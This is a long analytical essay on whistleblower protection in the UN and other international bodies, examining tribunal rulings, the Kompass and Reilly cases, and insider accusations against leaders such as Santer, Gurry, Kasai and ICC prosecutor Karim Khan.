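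Only 40 per cent of the people who said they had suffered retaliation reported it, and only about a quarter of those went to an ethics office. So roughly ten of every 100 reached an ethics office. If 7 per cent of those ten succeeded, fewer than one of the original 100 would get a finding of retaliation. The exact figure is unreliable because it combines a survey of people's own impressions with official case counts. But it suggests that the UN loses far more cases before the Ethics Office sees them than at the preliminary review.

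### James Wasserstrom and the tribunals

Staff whose claims fail at the Ethics Office can go to the Dispute Tribunal, whose rulings the Appeals Tribunal can overturn. Both tribunals can review only administrative decisions, which are decisions the Administration takes about an individual that directly affect the legal terms of that person's employment. James Wasserstrom lost most of his case because of this definition.

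Wasserstrom ran the unit that oversaw publicly owned companies for the UN mission in Kosovo. In 2007 he reported misconduct to OIOS. The mission closed his unit, ended his assignment and investigated him for a conflict of interest. Officials took his passport at the border, searched his car and home, sealed his office and put up posters with his photograph to keep him out of headquarters.

The mission did have grounds to ask questions. In May 2007, while still in his UN post, he had signed an employment agreement with Kosovo's post and telecommunications company and Pristina airport, which he was responsible for overseeing. He had not first asked whether this would be a conflict of interest.

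The Ethics Office found a prima facie case that July, and he received special leave with full pay. In April 2008, OIOS reported that the mission had decided to close his office before he cooperated with investigators. OIOS thought some of the other measures, such as the searches and posters, were excessive but found no evidence that they were retaliatory. The Ethics Office accepted these findings and closed the case.

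In 2012 the Dispute Tribunal held that the Ethics Office should have looked into inconsistencies between the OIOS report and its annexes. The Tribunal did not find enough evidence that the closure of Wasserstrom's office was retaliation, but in 2013 it awarded him $50,000 for distress and public humiliation. It added $15,000 for legal costs because the Secretary-General had deliberately disobeyed its orders to disclose documents.

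In June 2014 the Appeals Tribunal cancelled the $50,000 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, which have no direct legal consequences, so no tribunal can review them. In its view, Wasserstrom should instead have challenged the closure, the end of his contract and the searches, after first asking the Administration to re-examine each decision. He argued that an appeal he filed in 2008 met this requirement, but the majority disagreed.

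Judge Mary Faherty replied in her dissent that the Ethics Office's finding had ended his claim and denied him every remedy in the policy, so it clearly did affect his employment. The policy did not state that he had to request another review first. She was right about the practical effect. The majority's approach leaves claimants a remedy only if they know they must pursue the Administration separately.

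All three judges upheld the $15,000 award for costs, which was all he had won seven years after his complaint. The money presumably came from the UN's budget rather than from the officials who had withheld the documents. A leader who does not mind an award of that size can obstruct a tribunal for a long time.

Later that year, the UN Appeals Tribunal's *2014-UNAT-475, Gehr* (2014) applied the same reasoning to a finding that there was no prima facie case. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *UNDT/2016/124, Wilson* (2016) confirms that a complaint to the Ethics Office does not replace the tribunals' own filing requirements. The Staff Rules normally give claimants 60 days to ask the Administration to re-examine a decision, while the Ethics Office accepts claims for six months. Someone who relies on the Ethics Office alone can therefore lose her right to a hearing before the office responds.

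A claimant who wins at the tribunal may still not get her job back. The tribunal can cancel a dismissal, but its statute lets the Administration pay compensation instead, normally no more than two years' net base salary. In one case that the United Nations summarises, the Appeals Tribunal justified a larger award on the grounds that the Administration was unlikely to reinstate the employee. It also accepted the refusal of damages for distress because the distress was not corroborated. In the 1950s, the American staff whom Trygve Lie dismissed similarly received money but not their jobs. A Secretary-General who wants to remove a whistleblower can therefore often do so if the organisation pays compensation.

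### What changed after 2014

The January 2017 policy addressed part of the Wasserstrom judgment. Staff still cannot challenge the Ethics Office's recommendations before the tribunals, but they can now challenge how the Administration responds to them, or its failure to respond, such as when a department ignores a finding of retaliation. The policy also let claimants whose cases failed the preliminary review take them to the Ethics Panel's alternate chair. The November revision required the alternate chair to hear both sides and the Secretary-General to review the policy every year. It also allowed the Ethics Office to recommend moving the retaliator instead of the victim.

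The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) shows that the Administration still has a great deal of control. In 2019 Reilly, who worked at the UN human rights office, reported that its former deputy head had misrepresented her academic credentials. When the office transferred Reilly to another section, she asked for protection. The Ethics Office accepted that she had taken part in a protected activity but saw no link between that activity and the transfer.

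An alternate chair disagreed in July 2020. He found a prima facie case and recommended giving the complainant a suitable regular post, or an investigation if the human rights office refused. The Under-Secretary-General in charge of management rejected his recommendations, objecting that he had reopened older complaints that the tribunals had already settled, had not asked the Administration for comments and had made the investigation conditional. The director of the Ethics Office then asked for an investigator other than OIOS because OIOS at least appeared to have a conflict of interest. The Under-Secretary-General rejected that request too, and the case went to OIOS.

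The Appeals Tribunal upheld her decisions in June 2025, reasoning that the Secretary-General has the final say on corrective measures. She was right to complain about the missing comments, since the bulletin required the alternate chair to ask for them. But under the same bulletin, the Ethics Office is to implement the alternate chair's recommendations, and here a senior Administration official rejected a finding against the Administration. Another alternate chair reviewed the matter afresh in 2021, and the UN Appeals Tribunal dismissed Reilly's challenge to that as well.

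Staff may do better by challenging the harmful decision directly. According to the blog XUNICEF News and Views (2025), the Dispute Tribunal ruled in 2025 that the UN pension fund had unlawfully ended a senior investment officer's employment in retaliation for whistleblowing. He had objected to changes in how the fund measured its bond investments because he thought the changes exposed it to undue risk. OIOS then investigated him and searched his private emails and messages. The Appeals Tribunal has the power to overturn this first-instance ruling.

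The tribunals offer less to staff who act together. In 2026 the Dispute Tribunal dismissed a case by 438 staff members about the expiry of their places on recruitment rosters, partly because its statute does not allow collective applications. Abdellaoui (2026), in *What Dispute Tribunal Reveals About the UN Internal Justice System*, criticises the ruling from a staff representative's viewpoint. The case did not concern retaliation, but if a whole department refused an improper order and its head punished everyone, each staff member would presumably have to bring a separate case.

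### The American funding condition

Outside pressure probably helped bring about the 2017 reforms. The US law that made 15 per cent of the American contribution depend on whistleblower protection also required the UN to give whistleblowers access to external arbitration when they appealed for relief. The January 2017 policy did not include arbitration, so the Government Accountability Project concluded that Congress still had to withhold part of the money.

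An arbitrator from outside the UN could examine the Ethics Office's findings, which the tribunals cannot do, and could order a remedy that the Ethics Office can only recommend. The present bulletin does not provide for arbitration.

The condition may no longer apply in late 2026, because it was part of an annual spending act and Congress has to keep renewing it. It also gives the UN little reason to change its rules if the United States will withhold the money anyway. A large donor can use its money against an honest executive head as easily as against a dishonest one, as the removal of José Bustani from the chemical weapons agency suggests. The General Assembly could avoid that danger by adopting outside arbitration itself, since it created the tribunals and can amend their statutes.

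## The Anders Kompass case

In July 2014 Anders Kompass, a Swedish director at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave French diplomats a confidential UN report. It contained allegations that soldiers, most of them French, had sexually abused children in the Central African Republic. His superiors asked him to resign, suspended him and requested a misconduct investigation. The investigators cleared him in January 2016, but he resigned later that year.

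The United Nations' *Report of an independent review on sexual exploitation and abuse* (2016) gives the fullest account of the case. A panel led by Marie Deschamps, a former judge of the Supreme Court of Canada, delivered the findings in December 2015. The panel interviewed more than 130 people, saw thousands of UN documents and let the officials it criticised reply. It did not investigate the abuse itself, and it chose not to interview the children again.

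### From the camp to the French mission

Fighting in the Central African Republic had driven tens of thousands of people into M'Poko, a camp in the capital, Bangui. The Security Council had authorised a French force, Sangaris, to help protect civilians, but France commanded it. In May and June 2014, a human rights officer from the UN mission and local UNICEF staff interviewed six boys from the camp. The boys said soldiers had abused them or other children and given them food or small sums of money in return. Some gave names or described tattoos, and one said the abuse was still going on.

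The officer told senior French officers, without details, that she had heard of abuse near the camp. They apparently did nothing. Her section head, Renner Onana, wanted to keep the matter quiet. An earlier report on Chadian troops had caused a row that ended with Chad withdrawing them, and he expected an accusation against France to be just as sensitive. He placed the boys' accounts in broad reports that also covered killings and torture by other forces. The mission head, Babacar Gaye, received a summary on 1 June and several reminders that summer. He once asked for an urgent cable to headquarters, but his staff never sent it.

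At the end of June, the officer emailed her interview notes to Geneva without telling Onana. They reached Kompass in July, and on the 23rd he told France's deputy ambassador what they contained. At the diplomat's request, he then handed over a copy that included the children's names. The French mission acknowledged receipt in a letter dated 30 July, and French investigators arrived in Bangui on 1 August. By then, another UN official, the special representative for children and armed conflict, had also told France about the allegations.

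According to the panel, Kompass informed his superior, the Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights, on 7 August and gave her a copy of the notes. She raised no objection and later forgot the conversation.

### The request to resign and the suspension

Seven months passed before anyone accused Kompass of wrongdoing over the notes. On 6 March 2015 the new High Commissioner, Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, learned that Kompass had given them to France. Zeid already suspected him of leaking a confidential UN position to a different government in the hope of a promotion. On 10 March Zeid heard that OIOS would probably close its inquiry into that earlier allegation for lack of evidence. The next day he asked his deputy to speak to Kompass about the disclosure to France, and on 12 March she asked Kompass to resign, but he refused.

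Kompass said the deputy had told him that the UN's head of peacekeeping also wanted his resignation. The UN did not contest this before the Dispute Tribunal, but she denied it to the panel, which found no independent evidence for it.

Zeid then turned to officials whose offices are supposed to be independent of management. Susana Malcorra, the Secretary-General's chief of staff, helped him arrange a meeting on 20 March with the director of the Ethics Office, the head of human resources and Carman Lapointe, the head of OIOS. Zeid knew so little about the facts that he told them the events had happened in Mali. They met again on 8 April. The next day, the ethics director suggested further enquiries, but Zeid asked OIOS for a formal investigation, and Lapointe opened one within hours.

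Miranda Brown, one of Kompass's colleagues, testified to a US Senate committee that the UN placed him on leave with full pay on 17 April and that he left his office under escort (Brown, 2016, *Testimony of Miranda Brown*). The UN said the leave would stop him from destroying evidence or influencing witnesses. It told the tribunal that the officer who had written the notes feared "problems" because she worked in his chain of command.

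The United Nations Dispute Tribunal suspended the leave on 5 May in *Kompass v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2015). The judge doubted that the official who ordered the leave had the authority to do so. He also noted that Kompass openly admitted the disclosure and could already have destroyed evidence in the five weeks since he was asked to resign. The panel later found that Zeid had asked to delay Kompass's suspension by a week because of his own travel, which he would hardly have done if evidence were at risk. Nine days after the tribunal's order, the UN told Kompass that it had withdrawn the leave.

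Brown told the Senate that the tribunal had ruled the suspension unlawful, but the order was only interim. The tribunal found "serious and reasonable doubts" about the leave and did not consider whether Kompass had been right to give France the notes.

The investigation continued, and Kompass asked the tribunal to halt it. He showed the judge an email in which Lapointe had written of him that "ignorance will not be an excuse". The judge refused in July, in a second order also titled *Kompass v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2015). He held that opening an investigation is only a preparatory step, which the tribunal cannot normally review, and that any bias was not obvious enough to justify an exception. He thought Lapointe's email might simply have set out her reasons for investigating.

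### The case against Kompass

The UN leadership had two serious objections. Kompass had given a government the unredacted names of child victims and of the staff who interviewed them, while the children still lived in the camp within reach of the soldiers they had accused. He had also acted without approval. Lapointe believed Kompass needed specific permission from the High Commissioner, a redacted text and a formal diplomatic note. Zeid told the *New York Times* that Kompass had done "the right thing wrongly", according to IRIN's *Top UN whistleblower resigns, citing impunity and lack of accountability* (2016).

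The panel rejected the charge that Kompass lacked authority. UN policies allowed human rights staff to share information about abuses with governments that needed it, and his job description told him to hold informal meetings with governments. Human rights staff in several regions told the panel that they did this routinely and could not work well without it. The panel also found no sign that he had acted for personal gain.

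It did criticize him on some points. He had relied on an oral promise of confidentiality when he should have obtained a written one. The office does not normally share raw interview notes. In August 2014 he told Onana that he had passed on the information in the notes, but did not say that he had handed over the notes themselves.

The panel argued that the UN could not really have considered the disclosure of the children's names dangerous, because many officials knew about it by early August 2014 and none of them moved the children out of the camp or even looked for them until May 2015. This is a good answer to officials who raised the danger only seven months later, when they wanted grounds for discipline, but it is much weaker evidence that the children were safe. UNICEF had passed the children to a local charity that saw them for a single two-hour session, so the failure to protect them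 from reprisals may have been part of the same neglect.

The later actions of the UN's lawyers provide a better defence of Kompass. When French prosecutors asked to interview the human rights officer, the Office of Legal Affairs claimed immunity for her and made them submit written questions. It told her not to answer any about victims, witnesses or places, although it knew that France already had the full notes. The UN did not waive her immunity or agree to send an unredacted copy until July 2015. If Kompass had sent a redacted version through the proper channels, the prosecutors might have waited a year for the names.

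### What the panel found about the offices

The panel had to decide which officials, if any, had abused their authority. To find abuse, it required a seriously improper use of a position, or a failure to use it, that harmed a person or the organisation. Errors of judgement did not count as abuse. The report identifies officials by title, and the names below come from IRIN.

| Official | Conduct the panel criticised | Abuse of authority |
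|---|---|---|
| Babacar Gaye, head of the UN mission | Did not act on repeated warnings about the abuse | Yes |
| Renner Onana, head of the mission's human rights section | Obscured the allegations in broad reports and did not protect the children | Yes |
| Carman Lapointe, head of OIOS | Discussed the case with the complainant, then opened an investigation without the usual review | Yes |
| Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, High Commissioner for Human Rights | Pursued an investigation after making up his mind about Kompass's motives | No |
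| Susana Malcorra, the Secretary-General's chief of staff | Helped arrange a meeting that endangered the independence of two offices | No |
| Director of the Ethics Office (not named) | Attended both meetings | No |

At OIOS, staff normally assess a complaint, a deputy makes a recommendation, and the director of investigations decides whether to proceed. In the Kompass case, Lapointe made the decision herself, without documented advice. She had done so only a few times, and two of them concerned Kompass. The panel thought she had failed to ask some obvious questions, such as why anyone would call it a leak when the French mission had sent an official letter of receipt. Her director of investigations withdrew from the case.

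Malcorra's office invited the ethics director because Kompass might claim protection as a whistleblower. She therefore sat with his superiors while they discussed how to discipline him, although she would have had to decide whether they were retaliating if he made such a claim. The panel held that she should have left the first meeting and refused to attend the second. It cleared her of abuse partly because Kompass never asked her office for protection, so no conflict of interest arose. That seems lenient, since nobody who knew about the meetings would have expected a fair hearing from her.

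The panel cleared Zeid on the grounds that he had only made requests, and that the officials he asked were senior enough to refuse. But the meetings had made refusal less likely, and Lapointe granted Zeid's request the same day. An executive head who controls budgets and appointments would have even less need to give orders.

### Miranda Brown's testimony

Brown, a former Australian diplomat, was acting head of the human rights office's Africa branch in August 2014. She supported the disclosure by Kompass, her supervisor. Five days after his suspension, she wrote to American diplomats in Geneva, whom she knew from her previous career, to report what she saw as an abuse of authority. She enclosed documents, including the report on the children.

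In April 2016 she told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee why junior human rights officers often stay silent about abuses by peacekeepers. Many live in remote camts where the peacekeepers are their only protection. One officer in South Sudan reported killings and torture by others but not abuses by peacekeepers, because she feared for the victims and herself. Most junior officers also have contracts of only one or two years. Their superiors in the mission may regard them as troublemakers if they report peacekeepers, because an offended government can withdraw troops the mission needs.

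Brown said that her whistleblowing, which included earlier complaints about the UN's intellectual property agency, had come at "considerable personal sacrifice", and that she had lost her job. The United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Brown v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2015) records an application by a staff member, presumably her, to suspend a decision ending her service on 21 May 2015, a month after she wrote to the Americans. The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation. She had stopped running her section in December 2014, before Zeid knew who had given France the notes, so her difficulties there may have begun earlier.

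### How the case ended

OIOS cleared Kompass on 8 January 2016, three weeks after the panel's report became public. The UN's spokesman said this proved the system worked. Brown replied that OIOS might well have found against Kompass if emails between senior officials had not reached AIDS-Free World, an American campaign group. The emails caused a public outcry, and several governments, according to IRIN, pressed Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, to act. He appointed the panel in June 2015.

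Brown is probably right that the outside attention helped, but some evidence also supports the spokesman's view. OIOS expected to drop the earlier leak allegation in March 2015, before the press had taken any interest, so its investigators were capable of reaching a conclusion the High Commissioner did not want. They might have cleared Kompass of the French disclosure without outside attention, but they probably would not have exposed their own chief's conduct.

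Ban accepted that the panel had described a UN that "failed to respond meaningfully" to reports of terrible crimes, according to UN News (2015). The panel's findings had little effect on the people it criticised. Gaye had already resigned in August 2015, after new accusations of rape and killing against UN peacekeepers, and Lapointe had left in September. Onana was still a senior official in the mission when IRIN reported on the case in 2016, and Zeid was still High Commissioner. Malcorra had become Argentina's foreign minister and was a candidate to succeed Ban, though António Guterres got the post.

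Kompass announced in 2016 that he would leave the UN on 31 August, a year before his contract ended. He told IRIN that the impunity of those who had abused their authority, and their unwillingness to express regret, showed that a lack of accountability was "entrenched in the United Nations". He had worked for the organisation for 21 years and reportedly already had a job arranged at the Swedish foreign ministry.

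In January 2018 French investigating judges closed the case without charging any soldier. Their decision does not show that the boys invented their accounts. The panel had warned that delays by Gaye, Onana and the UN's lawyers might have deprived the investigators of evidence, and nobody can now tell how much the delays affected the outcome.

### Telling the government of the accused

Kompass reported the soldiers to France, the state that employed them. This was risky because France had an interest in protecting its army's reputation, and the allegations reached prosecutors through its defence ministry. A dishonest ministry could have warned the soldiers, or used the children's names to find and silence them.

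Only France could recall, discipline and prosecute its troops. The UN had no such power, and the Central African Republic was in chaos. Kompass had few better options, and going to the press would have exposed the children to more people. France's quick response also supports his choice, whatever one thinks of the result.

Kompass's conduct superficially resembles the allegation against Yahav Lichner, the UNICEF official accused of secretly sending Israeli diplomats a confidential UN document. In both cases a government obtained a UN document it was not meant to have. But Kompass asked a government to investigate its own soldiers, accepted a letter of receipt and told his superior within about two weeks. A rule based only on whether a document was disclosed outside the UN would treat the two cases alike.

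### The five conditions

The first condition held because Kompass owed his duty to the organisation and its human rights policies, and because the panel judged his conduct by those policies rather than by the High Commissioner's wishes.

The second, that staff can see the misconduct, held only because the human rights officer bypassed her section head. Onana's reports alone would have left Geneva with a vague impression of abuses by many forces. Lapointe's conduct came to light in a similar way, through leaked emails.

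Kompass also met the third condition, because he could tell France, which was able to act. Officials inside the UN, however, had known about the allegations for weeks, and each seems to have assumed that another office was dealing with them.

Kompass partly met the fourth condition, surviving reprisal, and Brown probably did not. Kompass kept his salary throughout, and the tribunal returned him to work within a month. He was also unusually well placed to withstand reprisal, as a senior official near the end of his career with a government ready to employ him. His contract had less than three months left when the UN suspended him, so a junior officer in the same position could have lost her job when it expired.

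On the fifth condition, the human rights office could function without Kompass. His report succeeded because the soldiers took their orders from France, and France was willing to investigate them. If he had accused the High Commissioner of a crime, no government would have had that control over the accused. France also needed testimony from the officer who had conducted the interviews, and the UN's leaders used immunity to withhold it for almost a year. The leadership therefore controlled the cooperation that investigators needed, whereas a working check would have required the opposite.

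### Whether the 2017 bulletin would have helped

The policy in force in 2014 protected staff only if they reported misconduct by other staff. Brown told the Senate that UN leaders stressed that Kompass had reported national troops. The wider definition of wrongdoing in the 2017 bulletin should cover the abuse of children by soldiers the Security Council had sent to protect them.

Kompass would still have had trouble meeting the conditions for external disclosure. He could easily have shown that serious harm was continuing and that he had accepted no benefit. But he went to France within weeks of receiving the notes, so he could not have relied on six months of silence from an internal channel. Onana had obscured the evidence, but Kompass had no obvious reason in July 2014 to think that OIOS or his superiors in Geneva would destroy it or punish him. The internal channels were inadequate because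 none of them could give orders to French soldiers, but the bulletin does not recognise that as a reason for external disclosure.

Kompass's best defence would have been that talking to governments was part of his job, an argument the panel accepted but a junior officer could not have used.

The procedure might have failed him as well. His claim would have gone to the Ethics Office, whose director had attended the meetings about him, and then to OIOS, whose head had opened the investigation. Any request for a different investigator would have gone to the Secretary-General, whose chief of staff had helped arrange the first meeting. The bulletin also does not change the Dispute Tribunal's powers, so he still could not have stopped the investigation.

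## Cases in which insiders accused those at the top

Staff who accuse their own leader have a harder task than Anders Kompass, who reported soldiers with no authority over him. The leader may influence the inquiry and the accusers' careers, and the accusers need to find someone who can overrule the leader. In five prominent cases since 1998, insiders made accusations against the head of an international organisation or of a large part of one. In three of these cases, the leader left office.

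### Paul van Buitenen and the Santer Commission

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, had twenty members in the late 1990s, under President Jacques Santer of Luxembourg. The European Parliament could dismiss the commissioners only as a group, by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast.

Paul van Buitenen, a Dutch auditor at the European Commission, had complained internally about fraud and favouritism in its programmes. In December 1998 he sent a dossier to members of the European Parliament, and the Commission suspended him on half pay for disclosing confidential documents. A vote to dismiss the commissioners failed in January 1999, but the Parliament and the Commission agreed to have five independent experts examine the accusations.

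The experts reported on 15 March that they had found no commissioner personally involved in fraud, but that the commissioners had lost control of the departments they were supposed to run. They also found that Édith Cresson, the research commissioner, had shown favouritism by hiring an acquaintance, a dentist, as a scientific adviser. All twenty commissioners resigned that night rather than face another vote. Santer protested that the tone of the conclusions was unjustified, and Cresson denied wrongdoing. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had breached her duties by hiring the man, but it let her keep her pension.

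The Parliament was already refusing to approve the Commission's accounts for 1996, so van Buitenen was not the only cause of the resignations. But his documents gave members of the Parliament specific charges to pursue. The Commission reprimanded him, and he moved to another post in Luxembourg. In 2004, too late to help him, the EU introduced rules allowing officials to take evidence to the president of the Parliament.

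### Francis Gurry at WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, runs the international system for filing patents. Francis Gurry, an Australian lawyer, became its director-general in 2008. In April 2014 one of his deputies, James Pooley, an American, formally reported him for misconduct. Pooley alleged that Gurry had steered a computer contract to an acquaintance's company and had been behind the secret collection of DNA from staff to find the writer of anonymous letters about him. Gurry denied both accusations, and a month later the member states gave him a second six-year term.

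OIOS eventually investigated. Its early 2016 report did not support the DNA allegation, but it found that Gurry had intervened in the award of the contract and that this might be inconsistent with the standards expected of him. The report went to the ambassador who chaired WIPO's General Assembly, and most member states saw only a redacted version. Their representatives closed the case that year without disciplining Gurry, who served until his term ended in 2020. Pooley had left when his term ended in 2014.

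Miranda Brown, who later supported Kompass, had been an adviser to Gurry. She said she suffered retaliation at WIPO after objecting to its delivery of computers to North Korea. WIPO defended the delivery as ordinary technical assistance, and the Security Council's sanctions committee found no breach.

### Emma Reilly and the names given to China

Before meetings of the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, Chinese diplomats asked the UN human rights office whether particular activists would attend. In 2013 Emma Reilly, a lawyer at the office, complained to her superiors that colleagues were confirming names, which could expose the activists or their relatives in China to reprisals. She later took the matter to governments and journalists.

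The office admitted that it had confirmed names but disputed that this was dangerous. It said it did so only once an activist's accreditation was under way and after checking for obvious security risks, and that it stopped in 2015. Reilly alleged that the practice continued after that.

The UN dismissed Reilly in November 2021 for contacting governments and the press without authorisation. No High Commissioner left office over the names. Unlike the other insiders, who accused individuals of private abuses, Reilly accused an office of a policy that several of its heads had inherited.

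### Takeshi Kasai at the World Health Organization

Takeshi Kasai, a Japanese doctor, became the World Health Organization's regional director for the Western Pacific in 2019. In October 2021 staff filed an internal complaint accusing him of racist remarks, abusive management and passing sensitive information about vaccines to Japan. In January 2022 they emailed their accusations to senior leaders and members of the agency's Executive Board, and the press reported them soon afterwards. The complaint came from more than thirty staff, who did not give their names.

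Kasai admitted to being hard on staff but denied targeting any nationality or misusing information. He went on leave in August 2022 while the agency investigated. The states of the region then voted by 13 to 11 to end his appointment, and the Executive Board dismissed him in March 2023. The agency announced that investigators had found misconduct, but it did not publish their report.

Kasai ran a large regional office but not the whole agency. He did not control the investigators in Geneva, and the director-general could send him on leave. Staff complaining about the director-general would have had neither advantage.

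### The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and other grave crimes. Its 125 member states meet in an Assembly of States Parties, which has an executive committee called the Bureau. The Assembly elected Karim Khan, a British barrister, as prosecutor in 2021 for a nine-year term.

On 3 May 2024 the International Criminal Court's watchdog, the Independent Oversight Mechanism, received a report that Prosecutor Karim Khan had harassed a woman on his staff, according to *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and five other groups. Two colleagues she had confided in made the report. The watchdog interviewed the woman, but she did not want to file a formal complaint. According to ABC News' *International Criminal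 Court prosecutor won't step down during new probe*, the watchdog closed the matter within five days without questioning Khan, but advised him to limit his contact with her.

She has had several reasons for holding back. ABC News reported that she distrusted the watchdog. She also feared retaliation, according to Associated Press' *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work* (2026). In a later television interview, quoted in Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC*, she said she had been frightened of damaging the court's work. These reasons are common among people who work for a powerful superior and believe in their organisation, so a watchdog that waits for a formal complaint relies on the person with the most to lose by complaining.

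The watchdog may not have needed her complaint to investigate. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, points out that its mandate made it the only body allowed to investigate elected officials, and he cites a case in which it had investigated a staff member without a complaint. He suggests, only as a plausible guess, that the watchdog feared a legal challenge because the court had never written the watchdog's powers into its internal rules. The court's bar association had warned of this gap in 2018, when Khan was its president.

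Nothing further happened until the press reported the allegations in October 2024. Khan denied them and asked the watchdog to investigate. In November the Assembly's president, Päivi Kaukoranta, instead sought an outside investigation, which went to OIOS. That choice also raised a difficulty, because Khan's wife had once worked for OIOS investigating sexual harassment. Khan stayed in post until May 2025, when he took leave and his two deputies took over.

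### Four bodies and four assessments of Khan

OIOS reported in December 2025 that it had found evidence of "nonconsensual sexual contact" in Khan's office, at his home and on official trips. It also recorded an accusation that he had retaliated against two staff members who supported the woman. Its task was to establish facts, and it did not decide whether they amounted to misconduct.

The Bureau asked three outside judges for that assessment. After examining more than 5,000 pages of evidence, they advised in March 2026 that the findings did not establish misconduct or a breach of duty. They complained that the investigators had neither resolved inconsistencies nor indicated which witnesses they believed. The judges' conclusion meant that a serious disciplinary charge still had important gaps, but they had applied the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it did not mean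 that the woman had invented her account.

The Bureau disagreed with the judges. Documents that Reuters saw stated that Khan had had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer and should lose his job, according to Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation*. WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026) reports that the Bureau also concluded that he had tried to stop her from pursuing her allegations. The Bureau suspended him on 8 June and sent the case to the Assembly, according to UN News' *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Karim Khan dismissed* (2026).

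On 24 July 2026 the Assembly removed Khan by 82 votes to 13. The rules required a secret ballot and an absolute majority of all members, or 63 votes. The United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* transcribes Kaukoranta's announcement that Khan had committed serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty. She did not specify the conduct and described such proceedings as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 82 states thought he had forced himself on the woman, had an improper relationship with her, tried to silence her, or done some combination of these.

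Khan denies any inappropriate conduct and any sexual relationship, consensual or not. His lawyer, Tayab Ali, said Khan could not make submissions and was shut out of the session, according to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). Kaukoranta said the Assembly had considered Khan's earlier submissions to the judges and the Bureau. Both accounts can be true if Ali meant submissions to the Assembly itself. In any case, American sanctions prevented Khan from travelling to New York for the session.

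### Whether the removal was fair

Laucci mainly objects that the states changed the rules during the case. When OIOS began its work, only the court's watchdog had the right to investigate the prosecutor. The Assembly did not authorise outside investigators or set out the judges' role until December 2025, the month OIOS delivered its report. Laucci also argues that the new rules let the Bureau change the judges' assessment of how serious misconduct was, but not find misconduct where the judges had found none.

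FIDH reads the same rules differently. One of them allows the Bureau to recommend removal if it disagrees with advice that the facts "establish no misconduct or breach of duty". Laucci acknowledges this passage but thinks higher-ranking rules should override it. FIDH's reading is more convincing, because on Laucci's the passage would have little purpose. The judges' role was also advisory from the start, as the Bureau said in July 2025, eight months before anyone knew what they would advise.

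Laucci's complaint about the standard of proof is harder to answer. The UN's tribunals accept "clear and convincing" evidence of misconduct, while the ILO tribunal, which hears employment disputes from the criminal court, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to Laucci, OIOS did not adapt its methods to the stricter standard. If so, the states had another body judge the evidence by a stricter standard than OIOS had used to collect it. They then had to choose between dismissing a man on disputed evidence and returning him to an office where senior staff were afraid of him.

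Khan's team promised to use every available legal remedy, and Prospect later reported that it was still talking of a challenge. If the ILO tribunal agrees to hear him, an obvious precedent will be its judgment on José Bustani, whom states had dismissed without a fair hearing. Khan received a much fuller process than Bustani, including an outside investigation and a chance to respond in writing, but the independent judges in that process advised against the finding that cost him his job.

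The politics also resemble those of Bustani's case. A few weeks after the report to the watchdog, Khan applied for arrest warrants against Israeli leaders, and his supporters came to see the allegations as a smear. The United States imposed sanctions on him over the warrants, but it is not a member of the court and had no vote on his removal. His removal left the warrants in force. Two colleagues had reported him before he applied for the warrants, which counts against the theory that somebody invented the accusation in response, though his investigation of Israel was already under way.

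The insiders have suffered badly for making their accusations. The woman was at one point on suicide watch, and Khan's supporters suggested that she was working for Israel. One group of staff in his office wrote to the Assembly in April 2026 with serious concerns about his possible return, while another wrote in support of it, as The Muslim News reported. His deputies continue to run the office, and the states are not expected to elect a successor before 2027.

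### The cases side by side

The times below start with the first formal complaint or, for van Buitenen, with his disclosure to the Parliament. They end when the leader left, when the case closed or, for Reilly, when the UN dismissed her.

| Accused | Accusation | Channel | Who could act | Time | The leader | The insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santer Commission | Fraud and favouritism | Internal complaints, then members of Parliament | European Parliament | 3 months | All 20 commissioners resigned | Suspended, reprimanded and moved |
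| Francis Gurry, WIPO | Steering a contract; secret DNA collection | Formal report of misconduct | Member states | About 2 years | Completed his second term | Pooley left when his term ended |
| UN human rights office | Confirming activists' names to China | Superiors, then governments and the press | Secretary-General | About 8 years | No head left over it | Dismissed |
| Takeshi Kasai, WHO | Racism, abuse and misuse of information | Internal complaint, then emails to the Board | Executive Board | 17 months | Dismissed | Remained anonymous |
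| Karim Khan, criminal court | Sexual misconduct and retaliation | Court watchdog, then the press | Assembly of States Parties | Almost 27 months | Removed; denies wrongdoing | Two allegedly suffered retaliation |

The Parliament was by far the fastest to act. It could dismiss the Commission for running its affairs badly, without proving that any commissioner had committed a disciplinary offence. As a result, competent commissioners lost their posts along with Cresson. Khan's case took nine times as long, partly because the states had to write a procedure for it.

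Insiders benefited little when the leader they had accused was removed. Van Buitenen's career suffered even though his accusations helped bring down the whole Commission. Kasai's accusers probably did best because he could not easily identify them and because they were too numerous for the agency to dismiss the complaint as one person's grudge.

### Evidence and the power to remove

The three leaders may have left because, in each case, a body outside the leader's control had both the evidence and the power to remove him. The European Parliament had the experts' report, the health agency's Executive Board had its investigators' findings, and the court's Assembly had the file from OIOS. An investigator who has evidence but cannot remove the leader can do much less. In James Wasserstrom's case, for example, the Ethics Office could only make recommendations.

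Gurry's case does not fit the explanation well. Outside investigators had found that he intervened in a contract, and his member states could have acted on the finding, but he stayed in office. The explanation still partly holds, because most states never saw the full report and so had the power to act without the full evidence. But they could have insisted on seeing it, and some evidently preferred not to reopen the question of a man they had just re-elected. OIOS had also confirmed only part of the complaint, and a state might honestly have thought that interfering in one contract did not justify dismissal.

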